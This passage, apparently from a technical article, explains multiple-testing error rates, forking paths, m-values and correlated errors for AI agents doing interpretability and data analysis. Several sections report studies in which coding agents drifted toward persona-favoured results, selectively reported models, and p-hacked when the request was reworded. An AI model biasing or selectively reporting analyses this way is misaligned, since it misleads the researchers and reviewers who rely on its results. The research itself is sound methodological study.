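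Leaving out failures raises the false share when several agents test the same hypothesis on separate data and a single success is enough for a claim. It does not raise the share in the 40-effects example, where publishing the failed tests would leave all 80 of the ten agents' false claims in place. But publishing them would show readers how many tests were run, which they need to estimate how many claims could be false. The ten agents run 1,640 distinct tests, which would yield 82 false positives if every null hypothesis were true, so up to about 73% of the 112 claims could be false.

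### Several teams asking one question

Ioannidis gives a formula for this case. Let $R$ be the prior odds, meaning the number of real effects divided by the number of true null hypotheses among those tested. Let $\alpha$ be the significance level and $\beta$ the chance of missing a real effect, so power is $1-\beta$. If $n$ teams each run an independent study of the same question, and one significant result is enough for a claim, the probability that a claim is true is

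$$\text{PPV} = \frac{R(1-\beta^n)}{R(1-\beta^n) + 1 - (1-\alpha)^n}$$

PPV stands for positive predictive value. When $n$ teams test for an effect, the probability that none of them claims to find it is $\beta^n$ if the effect is real and $(1-\alpha)^n$ if the null hypothesis is true.

With prior odds of 0.1, a significance level of 0.05 and 80% power, the PPV for one team is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.05), or 62%. If ten teams test the same hypothesis, at least one will almost certainly detect the effect if it is real, but if it isn't, the chance of at least one false positive rises from 5% to 40%. The PPV falls to about 0.1/(0.1 + 0.401), or 20%. As more teams join, it approaches 9%, the share of hypotheses that were true before anyone tested them.

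*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) applies the same reasoning to generative AI. A convincing result is evidence of a real effect only if it would be less likely without one, and trying many analyses shrinks that difference in likelihood. At the 0.05 level, about 14 independent analyses are enough to make at least one false positive more likely than not when there is no real effect.

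The low figures depend on accepting a claim when only one of many tests is significant. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended the formula to require several significant results. With the same prior odds, significance level and power, a claim with at least three significant results out of ten is true 90% of the time. When only about one hypothesis in 10,000 is true, a claim needs eight significant results out of ten to reach 70%. These figures assume that the teams report all their results.

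They also assume independent data. The formula multiplies the teams' error probabilities, which is correct only if the errors are independent, as when each team collects its own sample. Ten agents that run an identical test on identical activations get the same p-value ten times, so if the first result is a false positive, the other nine are too. The extra agents add no new evidence and no new false claims, so $n$ in the formula is 1 however many agents there are, and the PPV stays at 62%.

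In the 40-effects example, if ten agents all test the same 200 hypotheses on the same activations, the merged list still has 32 true claims and 8 false ones. If they test them on ten separate samples of prompts and report every success, the list has 40 true claims and about 64 false ones. Agents that use overlapping prompts and slightly different tests will usually fall in between.

Critics have objected that the formula makes research look worse than it is. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a response also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argue that the model severely understates the evidence a study can provide. Ioannidis (2007) replied under the same title that the equations work with any significance level, not just 0.05. The exact p-value makes a large difference. If each real effect in the 40-effects example is 2.8 times its standard error (the typical size of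 the noise in an estimate), which gives 80% power, then 96% of all claims are false with a hundred agents. But among claims with a p-value below 0.0001, the expected counts are about 5.5 true claims and 1.6 false ones, so only about 23% are false.

The formula also treats each hypothesis as either true or false, as *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* points out. Since a component's effect is almost never exactly zero, the prior odds that a hypothesis about a language model is true depend on the minimum effect size researchers choose.

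### When every agent controls its own errors

Having each agent correct for its own tests and keep its own FDR at 5% doesn't control the FDR of the merged list. Suppose 90 out of 100 agents test only true null hypotheses. Any claim from one of these 90 is false, so an FDR of 5% means each has a 5% chance of reporting anything. On average, 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 of them report something false. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is 99%. The other 85 or so correctly report nothing, so they add nothing to the merged list.

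How much this matters depends on how many true claims come from the ten agents that have real effects to find. If each of the ten reports one true claim, and the other agents report 4.5 false claims on average, 31% of the merged list is false. If each of the ten instead reports 20 claims, one of them false, the merged list has 204.5 claims on average, of which 14.5, or 7%, are false.

The second case fits Efron's argument in *Simultaneous inference* (2008) that separate FDR analyses are usually legitimate. The FDR is a rate, so if 5% of the claims in each of several large groups are false, about 5% of the combined claims are false. Efron notes that this can fail when the expected number of discoveries is very small, as it is for agents searching a layer with little to find.

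In *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011) studied what happens when researchers look only at the promising families of tests. Suppose a researcher reads only the reports of agents that found something. If all of an agent's null hypotheses are true and it still reports a finding, that finding is false. No correction can therefore guarantee a 5% error rate within every selected agent's family of tests.

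Even the average over selected families can be far above 5%. One of their examples has 100 families, and every null hypothesis is true. A Bonferroni correction keeps each family's chance of a false claim at 5%. The researcher selects a family if its smallest uncorrected p-value is below 0.05.

| Hypotheses per family | Families selected | Average share of selected families with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
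| 20 | 64% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 40% | 12.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 50.6% |

Stricter selection raises the error rate among the families that remain. To correct for this, Benjamini and Bogomolov multiply the significance level by the share of families selected. If each agent's tests form a family and 20 of 100 agents look promising, each of the 20 has to use a level of 0.05 × 20/100 = 0.01. The basic proof assumes that p-values in different families are independent, which is doubtful for agents that share activations. For Bonferroni and for Benjamini and Hochberg's FDR procedure, a certain form of positive dependence is also enough. Applying the correction also requires knowing the total number of agents, including those that found nothing.

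It controls an average over agents, which can differ a lot from the FDR of the merged list. In another of their examples, 36 selected families each have one discovery, and all 36 are true. Four more families have ten discoveries each, half of them false. The average false share per family is 5%, but 20 of the 76 discoveries are false, or 26%. The average suits someone who reads each agent's report separately, but someone who uses the merged list as a catalogue of features needs the false share of the whole list.

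### Why the most striking effects are exaggerated

Even when a selected effect is real, its estimated size is probably too large. An estimate is the true effect plus noise, and choosing the largest of many estimates favours those with large, positive noise. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. Among 100 independent estimates of effects that are all zero, the largest is on average 2.5 standard errors above zero, and among 10,000 it is 3.9.

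*The projack*, a 2015 paper on the problem, gives a clear example from genetics. Ten genetic markers for psoriasis were among the most significant of 480,000 in a study of 2,750 people, but all ten had weaker effects in a follow-up with 10,000 people. The largest effect shrank comparatively little, so a large estimate isn't necessarily a bad one.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the exaggeration worse, as *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* points out for brain imaging. If the true effect is again 2.8 standard errors, the estimates that reach significance at the 0.05 level average about 3.15 standard errors, which is 12% too high. A Bonferroni correction for 200 tests lowers the threshold to 0.00025, which removes nearly all the false claims. But only 19% of true effects of this size then pass, and their estimates average 4.2 standard errors, which is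 50% too high.

In an underpowered study, a real effect may reach significance only because noise has inflated it. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes being especially impressed by a significant result from a small sample as the fallacy that "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger". Larger samples reduce the inflation. In simulations with a million genetic variants, *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* found that the share of significant variants with greatly overestimated effects fell as the sample grew from 30,000 to 300,000.

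An exaggerated estimate can also make the follow-up experiment too small. Suppose a researcher assumes the 4.2 is accurate and plans a new experiment with 80% power to detect an effect of that size. The researcher would use only 44% as many prompts as the original search. Because the true effect is smaller, the real power would be about 46%, and the experiment would be more likely than not to miss the effect.

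### Which tests to count together

All these error rates depend on which tests are grouped into a family, and statisticians disagree about how to group them. In the example with a hundred agents, a family could cover a single claim, one agent, one project or the whole dataset. The table assumes ten projects of ten agents each, a Bonferroni correction within each family, and real effects of 2.8 standard errors.

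| Family | Tests in it | Threshold | Real effects found, of 40 | False claims by all 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 1 | 0.05 | 32 | 800 |
| Agent | 200 | 0.00025 | 8 | 4 |
| Project | 1,640 | 0.00003 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Dataset | 16,040 | 0.000003 | 1 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni is a strict correction, and a procedure that controls the FDR would usually find more of the real effects. But the choice of the family of tests matters a great deal.

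Rubin (2024) argues in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* that when one test decides one hypothesis, its error rate stays at 5% even if researchers make millions of such decisions on the same dataset. A correction is necessary only when passing any one of several tests would be enough to establish the claim. By this reasoning, "feature 26371 tracks sentiment" needs no correction, but "some feature in this layer tracks sentiment" does. A claim that nine attention heads are all essential also needs no correction, provided that researchers name the nine in advance and require all nine tests to pass. This exemption does not apply if they pick the nine from a larger set because those heads passed.

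*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (Rubin, 2026) contrasts Rubin's view with that of the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who counts every test that researchers ran. Suppose they run 20 independent tests and report only the thirteenth because it was the only significant one. Mayo's error rate is up to 64%, the chance of at least one significant result if all 20 null hypotheses are true. Rubin's is 5%, the chance that the thirteenth test is significant if its null hypothesis is true.

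Rubin's argument works for a hypothesis that someone cared about before the search. It is much less useful for a list assembled by searching, and Rubin explicitly sets false discovery rates aside. In the example with a hundred agents, each true null hypothesis has only a 5% chance of producing a claim, yet 96% of the claims on the merged list are false. Both figures are correct, but anyone who picks a claim because it is on the list needs the 96% figure.

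Treating each agent's tests as a separate family is convenient because the agent can count them, but the boundary is arbitrary. Splitting the same tests evenly among ten agents, instead of giving them all to one, makes the Bonferroni threshold ten times more lenient.

Research projects face a similar problem. *Contract farming and rural transformation*, a field experiment in Benin, notes that economists have not agreed on whether to correct for multiple outcomes, multiple subgroups or both, and reports four corrections. *Prognostic and Spatial Organization of Tertiary Lymphoid Structures in Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma*, a 2026 cancer study, groups comparisons that share a dataset, quantity, biological level and type of analysis, and controls the false discovery rate within each group. It acknowledges that this does not control error across the whole study. It also cannot show that the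 researchers defined most of the groups before looking at the data.

If the family included every test run on the dataset, it would cover every agent that uses the same activations. But the number of tests is often unknown, and with an open dataset the family may never be complete. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2023) describes public databases where independent researchers run their own tests at different times, and where overlapping data can make the results depend on each other in arbitrary ways.

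Correcting many tests as one large family can also distort the results within parts of it. Efron describes a study that compared brain scans from six dyslexic children and six other children at 15,443 locations. A combined analysis at an FDR of 10% found 198 significant locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Separate analyses of the two halves found 281 in the front and none in the back. The many strong results at the front had made the combined threshold too lenient for the back and too strict for the front. The same could happen if tests from a layer with many real effects were combined with tests from a layer with almost none.

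Benjamini and Bogomolov suggest defining families by whatever the final report makes claims about. Their example is a study that tested 448,293 genetic variants against 31,622 locations in the brain. The original researchers treated each location as a family but presented individual variants as their findings. Benjamini and Bogomolov would have made each variant a family, because the researchers wanted to draw conclusions about variants. In a language model, a catalogue of what each feature responds to would need one family per feature, covering all the labels that any agent tried. A report on which features track sentiment would need one family for that label, covering all the features that any agent tested.

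## Forking paths inside one agent's analysis

A log of every test still leaves out the forking paths, the analyses an agent could reasonably have run but didn't. These paths are mostly invisible when humans do the analysis, but they are easier to measure with agents because researchers can give the same question to many copies of an agent and record every analysis the copies try.

### Nearly a thousand ways to test one feature

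Suppose an agent has to test, by intervention, whether Pythia-70M uses a sentiment feature when it completes a film review. The agent must make at least seven choices before it can start.

| Choice | Reasonable options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Early, middle or late | 3 |
| Token position | The adjective, the last token or every token | 3 |
| Kind of intervention | Set the activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt | 3 |
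| Output measure | Accuracy, probability of the right word, or the gap in score between a positive and a negative word | 3 |
| Prompt template | Three wordings of the review | 3 |
| Feature dictionary | A smaller or a larger sparse autoencoder | 2 |
| Threshold | A lenient or a strict cut-off for counting the feature as active | 2 |

Multiplying the number of options at each choice gives 972 analyses, and a competent researcher could defend almost any of them. One more choice between two options would double the number. If the feature had no effect, about 49 of the 972 would still be significant at the 0.05 level on average. An agent can benefit from having this many options without running all 972 analyses, because a first look at the activations can guide its choice.

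### One copying task, 75 circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much several of these choices matter when researchers search for a circuit. Each prompt was a string of unrelated words in which the first five words returned at the end, and the model had to produce the word that had followed them the first time. Only the words differed between conditions. They came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rarer to very common in the model's training text, or from a mixture of all four. The researchers drew three samples of prompts for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

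The main search method, ACDC, tests the connections between a model's components by replacing the signal along each one with the signal from a scrambled prompt. It drops a connection if the output changes by less than a threshold. All 75 circuits did better than 100 random circuits of the same size, so each would pass a common control.

In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different frequency bands had on average only 36.6% of their combined connections in common. Two circuits from the same band, found on different samples of prompts, had only 38.5% in common, so nearly all of the difference had nothing to do with word frequency. A researcher who compared only circuits from different bands could easily conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. The circuits were also interchangeable in use. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on another sample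 from its own band, the average accuracy in each model was between 99% and 102% of the original. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit helped on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band. They call this mismatch "phantom specialization".

Moving to the next higher or lower threshold changed a circuit's size by a factor of two to three. A different search method, which estimates the importance of connections from gradients, found circuits that shared only 28% to 60% of their connections with ACDC's.

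The kind of intervention could even change the conclusion. When the researchers replaced signals with those from a scrambled prompt, band-specific connections helped their own band slightly more than the others, and the difference was significant in all five models. When they used average signals instead, it was not significant in any of them. An agent that tried only one of these interventions would report either weak specialisation or no evidence of it. However, the lack of significance is only weak evidence that the advantage is absent, because in the three largest models the estimated advantage was bigger with average signals (5 to 7 percentage points, against 2 to 3) but too variable to be significant.

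The largest change came from how the researchers scored a circuit. Strict scoring keeps only the connections that the search selected. Lenient scoring, which Bayat Makou and colleagues describe as standard, keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections common to all five conditions reached about 12% accuracy under strict scoring and about 97% under lenient scoring.

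These results come from a copying task and a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, in models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. They suggest that claims about what a circuit can do are more robust than claims about its exact parts. On a new sample of prompts, the claim that a set of connections is enough for copying usually still held, but the claim that a particular connection belongs to the copying circuit often didn't.

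### Many human teams, one dataset

Human analysts disagree in the same way. In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked them whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, 2026). The estimated odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for light-skinned players (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, *ForkSCOPE*, 2026).

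Brain imaging is a closer parallel to interpretability, because its analyses also involve many processing steps. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) asked 70 teams to test the same nine hypotheses on the same functional MRI (fMRI) dataset. No two teams used the same workflow, and their conclusions varied considerably, even among teams whose intermediate brain maps were very similar.

Such disagreements are hard to explain afterwards. In a study where 73 teams estimated how immigration affects support for the welfare state, the factors the organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variance in the results. Balaji and colleagues report that 95.2% remained unexplained.

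Multiverse analysis is meant to show this variation. The researcher lists the reasonable options for each choice, runs every combination and reports the full range of results. For the sentiment feature, that would mean all 972 analyses. The method depends heavily on the list, because omitting reasonable options understates the uncertainty, and including arbitrary ones makes the sensible analyses hard to pick out. Writing the list by hand also takes time, and the list can include only options the writer thought of.

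### Two beliefs, one dataset

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, let agents do the exploring. They chose four questions on which human researchers disagree:

- Does immigration affect support for the welfare state?
- Does coffee affect health?
- Does social media affect teenagers' mental health?
- Does the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index?

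For each question they wrote two short personas with opposing beliefs and gave each persona to 20 agents, making 160 in all. The pro-immigration persona, for example, believed that immigration doesn't undermine support for social programs and may increase it. They gave every agent the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and no persona included a request for a particular result.

The agents were copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the language model Sonnet 4.6. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds. Their instructions were to vary seven kinds of choice, including the outcome, the sample and the control variables. An agent could see its earlier results when it planned the next round. After fitting all 100 models, it picked one as its main finding.

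On all four questions, agents with opposing personas reported systematically different results. For immigration, Miao and colleagues could compare the agents with 42 human teams whose views on immigration were on record. Each estimate was the change in support for welfare programs per percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. The estimates of pro- and anti-immigration human teams differed by 2.8 percentage points on average, and those of the agents differed by 2.0 points, about 72% of the human gap. The agents differed far more than the human teams in how certain their results appeared, with a gap in z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 5.7, compared with 0.6.

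The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, so that any remaining link with welfare attitudes was due to chance. The agents' estimates still differed by 0.8 points in the direction of their personas. With no effect to find, this gap must come from the agents' choices. The other 1.2 points in the real data may also come from those choices, because real countries differ in lasting ways that are related to immigration, which probably gives an agent more ways to reach a large estimate in either direction.

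Miao and colleagues had logged every model, so they could see where the gap arose. In round 1, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results. Their average estimates moved apart over the following rounds, which the researchers attribute to exploration. When the agents picked their final model, they favoured results that fitted their persona even more closely than the average model of round 10, which the researchers attribute to selection. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially on all four questions.

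In one example of exploration from the logs, two agents fitted a simple model and found the same slightly negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them in the next round. A statistician could defend either response, but each agent chose the one that suited its persona.

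The prompts may have strengthened this effect. They told the agent to recall its perspective at the start of every round, and the immigration personas held "strong views". An agent that reads a belief only once, at the start, might drift less.

Review did little to expose the problem. An AI reviewer first checked each final analysis and repaired faulty statistics. A second AI reviewer, built on a different company's model, then judged whether any remaining error was serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), and all the gaps above come from those that passed. Human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics also judged a sample of 40 analyses, and 31 (78%) were passed by a majority of their three reviewers. Pass rates were similar for opposing personas.

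These rates are weak evidence of quality, since the reviewers often disagreed with each other. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on only 28 of the 40 analyses. The reviewers also had little chance of noticing a biased search, because they saw a summary of the final model and none of the other 99. Each run of 100 models took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so someone who wanted a particular answer could run many agents and keep the report that best supported it.

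### Stated beliefs and explicit requests

Bertran and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 4,946 runs by agents built on four language models. The agents analyzed the football data, data from a trial of AI tools for programmers, and a US election survey with questions about television news. The researchers decided in advance what quantity every agent had to estimate. An AI auditor read the full transcript of each run and passed 3,303 runs (67%).

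Their five personas ranged from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that openly encouraged p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these two extremes by 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 on the programming trial. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs encouraged to p-hack and 21% of the runs with the most sceptical persona, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference by itself.

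In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (February 2026), Asher and colleagues ran 640 sessions with two coding agents, using data from four published studies that had found no effect. Both agents refused a direct request for significant results and called it misconduct, but they complied when the researchers asked them to explore alternative approaches and give an upper-bound estimate. According to Miao and colleagues' summary of this work, a hint about the expected direction produced only modest shifts.

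Stated beliefs thus had a clear effect in Miao and colleagues' study but only a small one in the other two. The length of the search may partly explain this difference. Miao and colleagues required 100 models and repeated the persona reminder in each round, whereas Bertran and colleagues gave each agent a single session of at most an hour. The studies also measured different things, and a consistent shift in estimates can be clear in the averages but change few verdicts.

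Another study, by Alizadeh and colleagues, used the same immigration survey and got a different result again. According to *SocSci-Repro-Bench* (2026), a blog article about the study, personas changed the agents' methods but not their estimates or verdicts. A prompt that asked for confirmation had a much larger effect. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026) reports that it raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%, because the agent kept its statistics but changed which results it reported. There is therefore strong evidence that agents follow explicit requests for a particular conclusion, but mixed evidence that a stated belief is enough to influence them. The evidence for the effect of a stated belief is strongest in long searches with feedback.

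Opposite conclusions can also look more contradictory than they are. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* gave two agents the same US health survey. The agent told to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer depressive symptoms reported a decrease of 0.0045 points on a depression scale per unit of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The agent told to find no link reported an estimate close to zero (p = 0.855), but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.0050 to 0.0060, which includes the first agent's estimate. An agent can make an effect seem to vanish by choosing a less precise analysis.

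### Choices that never reach the report

Bertran and colleagues sorted the agents' decisions into a fixed list of categories. Balaji and colleagues built ForkSCOPE to find the decisions without such a list. It uses language models to read the code and written report of each analysis, extract every analytic decision and group them into forks. A fork is a question with mutually exclusive answers, such as how to treat players with no skin-tone rating.

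They applied it to 204 of the agents' analyses of the football data and 19 by human teams, and found 317 forks with 777 options in total. Most of the forks were rare. Only 17 were both contested and common, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them. The fork count is approximate, because repeating the last stage on the same input gave from about 281 to 317 forks.

The choice most closely associated with an agent's verdict was how to calculate the standard errors, though the association doesn't prove that this choice caused the verdict. Readers interested in bias might easily skip that detail. They could also miss many other choices, because the written reports alone revealed only about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code and about 53% of those in the human teams' code.

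Fixed lists also miss many decision points. Bertran and colleagues' list had no counterpart for 60% of the most common ones that ForkSCOPE found. The seven choices for the sentiment feature are probably incomplete too. For example, they leave out whether to drop prompts that the model already gets wrong before the intervention, and how to handle words that the model splits into several tokens.

### The m-value and how agents estimate it

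Miao and colleagues propose the m-value (short for multiverse value), which measures how extreme a reported result is among the results of other acceptable analyses of the same data. A p-value instead considers how the result would vary across datasets if the analysis stayed fixed.

Let $D$ be the data, $A$ an analysis drawn at random from a stated distribution $\Pi$ of acceptable analyses, and $T(D,A)$ its result, such as a z-statistic. For a reported result $t_0$, the m-value is

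$$m(t_0) = 2\min\{\Pr[T(D,A)\le t_0],\ \Pr[T(D,A)\ge t_0]\}$$

The formula takes the share of analyses at least as extreme as the reported one in each direction and doubles the smaller share, as a two-sided p-value does. If the reported analysis is a random draw from $\Pi$, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Nobody knows the full set of acceptable analyses, so Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, it had five steps:

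1. A language model wrote a pro-immigration, an anti-immigration and a neutral persona.
2. Twenty agents per persona fitted 100 models each, and the system logged all of them, about 6,000.
3. The researchers removed models without a usable estimate, and then those that failed the AI review. This left 4,392.
4. They sorted the 4,392 z-statistics from lowest to highest.
5. For each reported result, they counted how many of these were at least as low and how many at least as high, divided the smaller count by 4,392 and doubled it.

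One human team had reported a very strong negative effect, with a z-statistic of −12.2. Its m-value was 0.03, so only about 66 of the 4,392 models gave a result that low. The middle 95% of the z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support either a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one.

Miao and colleagues compared 897 analyses by the 42 human teams with this reference set, which cost about $100. If the human analyses had been typical draws from the set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among significant results, 40% of the human ones had an m-value that low, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. It could also mean that human teams work differently from agents, since about 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent had tried.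 Each team contributed about 21 analyses on average, so a few unusual teams could account for many of the extreme results.

A small m-value shows that an analysis is unusual, not that it is wrong. Suppose 98 of 100 sampled analyses contain the same mistake, the reviewers overlook it, and the two correct analyses give the lowest estimates. The correct results then have m-values of 0.02 and 0.04, while the mistaken ones look typical.

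### What carries over to a model's internals

These agents analysed social and health data, football matches and a trial of programming tools, not the internals of a language model. The percentages depend on those datasets and prompts, and there is no reason to expect the same figures in interpretability.

The mechanism should carry over to agents, because it needs only many defensible choices, feedback between attempts, and a report that shows only the final analysis. An agent testing a feature can easily meet all three conditions. It often also starts with a hypothesis that it could favour. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system, for instance, the same agent proposes an explanation of a feature and then tests it.

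Confounding is less of a problem in research on a model's internals. Much of the dispute about immigration concerns which differences between countries to adjust for, and nobody can assign immigrants to countries at random. A researcher who changes an activation directly avoids that problem, although researchers can still disagree about which replacement value to use. They can also collect new data whenever they want. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* points out that agents reanalysing old medical data can't run the experiments that could settle a dispute. An agent with access to a model's activations can run such an experiment in minutes.

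More data won't remove the effect of the choices, however. Miao and colleagues split the variance of an estimate $\hat\beta$ into two parts, one for the data $D$ and one for the analysis $M$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta) = \mathbb{E}_M[\operatorname{Var}_D(\hat\beta \mid M)] + \operatorname{Var}_M[\mathbb{E}_D(\hat\beta \mid M)]$$

The first part is sampling noise, which shrinks towards zero as the researcher adds prompts. The second part is the disagreement between analyses, which adding prompts does not remove. With a million prompts, the 972 analyses of the sentiment feature would give very precise estimates that could still differ from each other. In the immigration study, the range of estimates across analyses was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval. The ratio could be much larger in interpretability, where researchers can easily add prompts and so narrow the confidence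 intervals.

Some of that disagreement would be real information about the model. If removing a feature matters at a late layer but not at an early one, both results can be correct. The same is partly true of surveys, where immigration might affect support for housing but not for health care. A researcher should therefore vary only the choices that should not matter if the claim is true. If the claim is that a feature affects sentiment at the middle layer, the layer is fixed and 324 of the 972 analyses remain. Preregistration would fix more choices before the agent sees any results.

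As a counterpart to Miao and colleagues' shuffled data, researchers could give an agent a model with random weights, without telling it, and let it run its whole search. How often the agent reported a learned mechanism would measure the false positives from its choices and tests combined.

### When every sampled agent has the same habit

An m-value compares a result only with the analyses that the agents happened to try. Suppose the sentiment feature appears to matter only when the agent sets it to zero, at the last token, with one prompt template. Of the 972 analyses, 36 meet all three conditions. If the other 936 all give smaller effects, a typical result from the 36 has about 18 analyses above it, so its m-value is 2 × 18/972, or 0.04, which marks it as fragile. But if all the sampled agents set features to zero at the last token with that template, the reference set contains only the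 36. The same result is then near the middle of the set, with an m-value close to 1.

There is some evidence of such habits. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, had AI models repeat a study that 164 human teams had done, and found that the models concentrated on a narrow set of choices. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a researcher gave Claude Code very little guidance and asked it for a multiverse analysis of an earlier experiment. It mostly varied the statistical model, adding or dropping random effects and interactions. The equivalent in research on a model's internals would be an agent that tries several statistical tests on a single kind of intervention.

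Miao and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the agent by rebuilding the reference set with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The two sets agreed on 93% of the decisions about whether a human result had an m-value below 0.05, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain the results. The agreement is weaker evidence against a habit common to both agents, since agents from different companies can overlook the same things. Personas don't guarantee variety either, because agents with opposite beliefs about sentiment features may still all set activations to zero.

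Researchers can break agents' known habits by assigning the layer, token position, kind of intervention and other options at random from a written list. This wouldn't help with choices missing from the list. ForkSCOPE can find some of those by analysing the agents' code, but only where their analyses differ. If every agent makes the same choice, a researcher has to notice the missing alternative and add it by hand.

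## Whether agreement between agents is independent evidence

A habit that all agents share can make a fragile result look typical or a false claim look confirmed. If five agents check a claim about a feature and all endorse it, the strength of that support depends on what each agent did to check the claim and how often the agents make the same mistakes.

### Four kinds of replication

Researchers use the word "replication" for at least four different checks. Suppose an agent screens the 32,768 features of Enkhbayar's autoencoder and reports that one tracks sentiment, but the association arose by chance in the sentences the agent used.

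If a second agent reran the first agent's code, it would get the same p-value, and the false claim would survive. Rerunning is still useful because it exposes missing files, invented numbers and reports that don't match the code.

The second agent could also write its own analysis of the same stored activations. If it compares ranks where the first agent compared averages, the p-value will change a little, but the feature will probably still pass, because both analyses use the same sentences, which happen to line up with the label. A reanalysis can catch programming mistakes and results that depend on one analysis choice.

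New prompts are a much better test of this claim. A pattern that arose by chance has only about a 5% probability of being significant again at the 0.05 level. But new prompts from the same generator can repeat a confound, as would happen with GPT-2's failures on prompts containing the word "keys".

Finally, someone could retrain the model from different random starting weights to test whether a mechanism is an accident of one training run. This is hard to do for a single feature, because feature 26371 in the original model won't correspond to feature 26371 in the new one. The agent has to search for a similar feature, and that search can also produce false positives. If it finds none, the claim may still be true of the original model, but it isn't true of such models in general.

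| Check | What changes | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | Nothing | Broken code, invented or miscopied numbers | A wrong method, a chance pattern |
| Reanalysing the same activations | The analysis | Programming mistakes, dependence on one choice | A chance pattern in the prompts |
| Testing new prompts | The prompts | Chance patterns, exaggerated effects | A confound in the old and new prompts alike |
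| Testing a newly trained model | The weights | Mechanisms peculiar to one training run | A method that finds the same pattern in any network |

Agents more often test a different existing model, which also changes the architecture and the training text. Success then supports a broader claim, but a failure is harder to interpret because several things changed at once.

### Why five endorsements can count as little more than one

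Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and each agent endorses true claims 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. An endorsement is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so one endorsement raises the chance that it is true to 31%. If five agents err independently and all endorse the claim, the factor of four becomes $4^5 = 1{,}024$, and the chance rises to 99%.

Now suppose that on 80% of claims the five agents reach the same verdict for a common reason, such as a bug in a tool they all use. On the other 20% they judge independently. Each agent is exactly as accurate as before, but the probability that all five endorse the claim is now

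$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.8^5 \approx 0.706$$

if the claim is true, and

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.2^5 \approx 0.160$$

if it is false. Five endorsements are then only 4.4 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, and they raise its chance of being true to 33%. The last four agents have added two percentage points.

In this example the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.8. A standard formula converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent agents. For $k$ agents whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, it is

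$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation of errors | Effective number of agents, out of 5 | Chance that a claim is true after five endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 67% |
| 0.39 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 31% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the agents' errors greatly weakens the evidence from their agreement. The effective number of agents can also overstate the evidence from a unanimous verdict. At a correlation of 0.39, five agents count as two. Two independent endorsements would raise the chance that the finding is true to 64%, but the five correlated ones raise it only to 42%, because shared errors produce unanimity. The exact figures depend on how errors come to be shared, and this simple model assumes that either all the agents share an error or none do.

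### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026) measured the correlation of 0.39 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. On the main dataset, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and five of them were equivalent to 1.96 on average. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above about 2.6.

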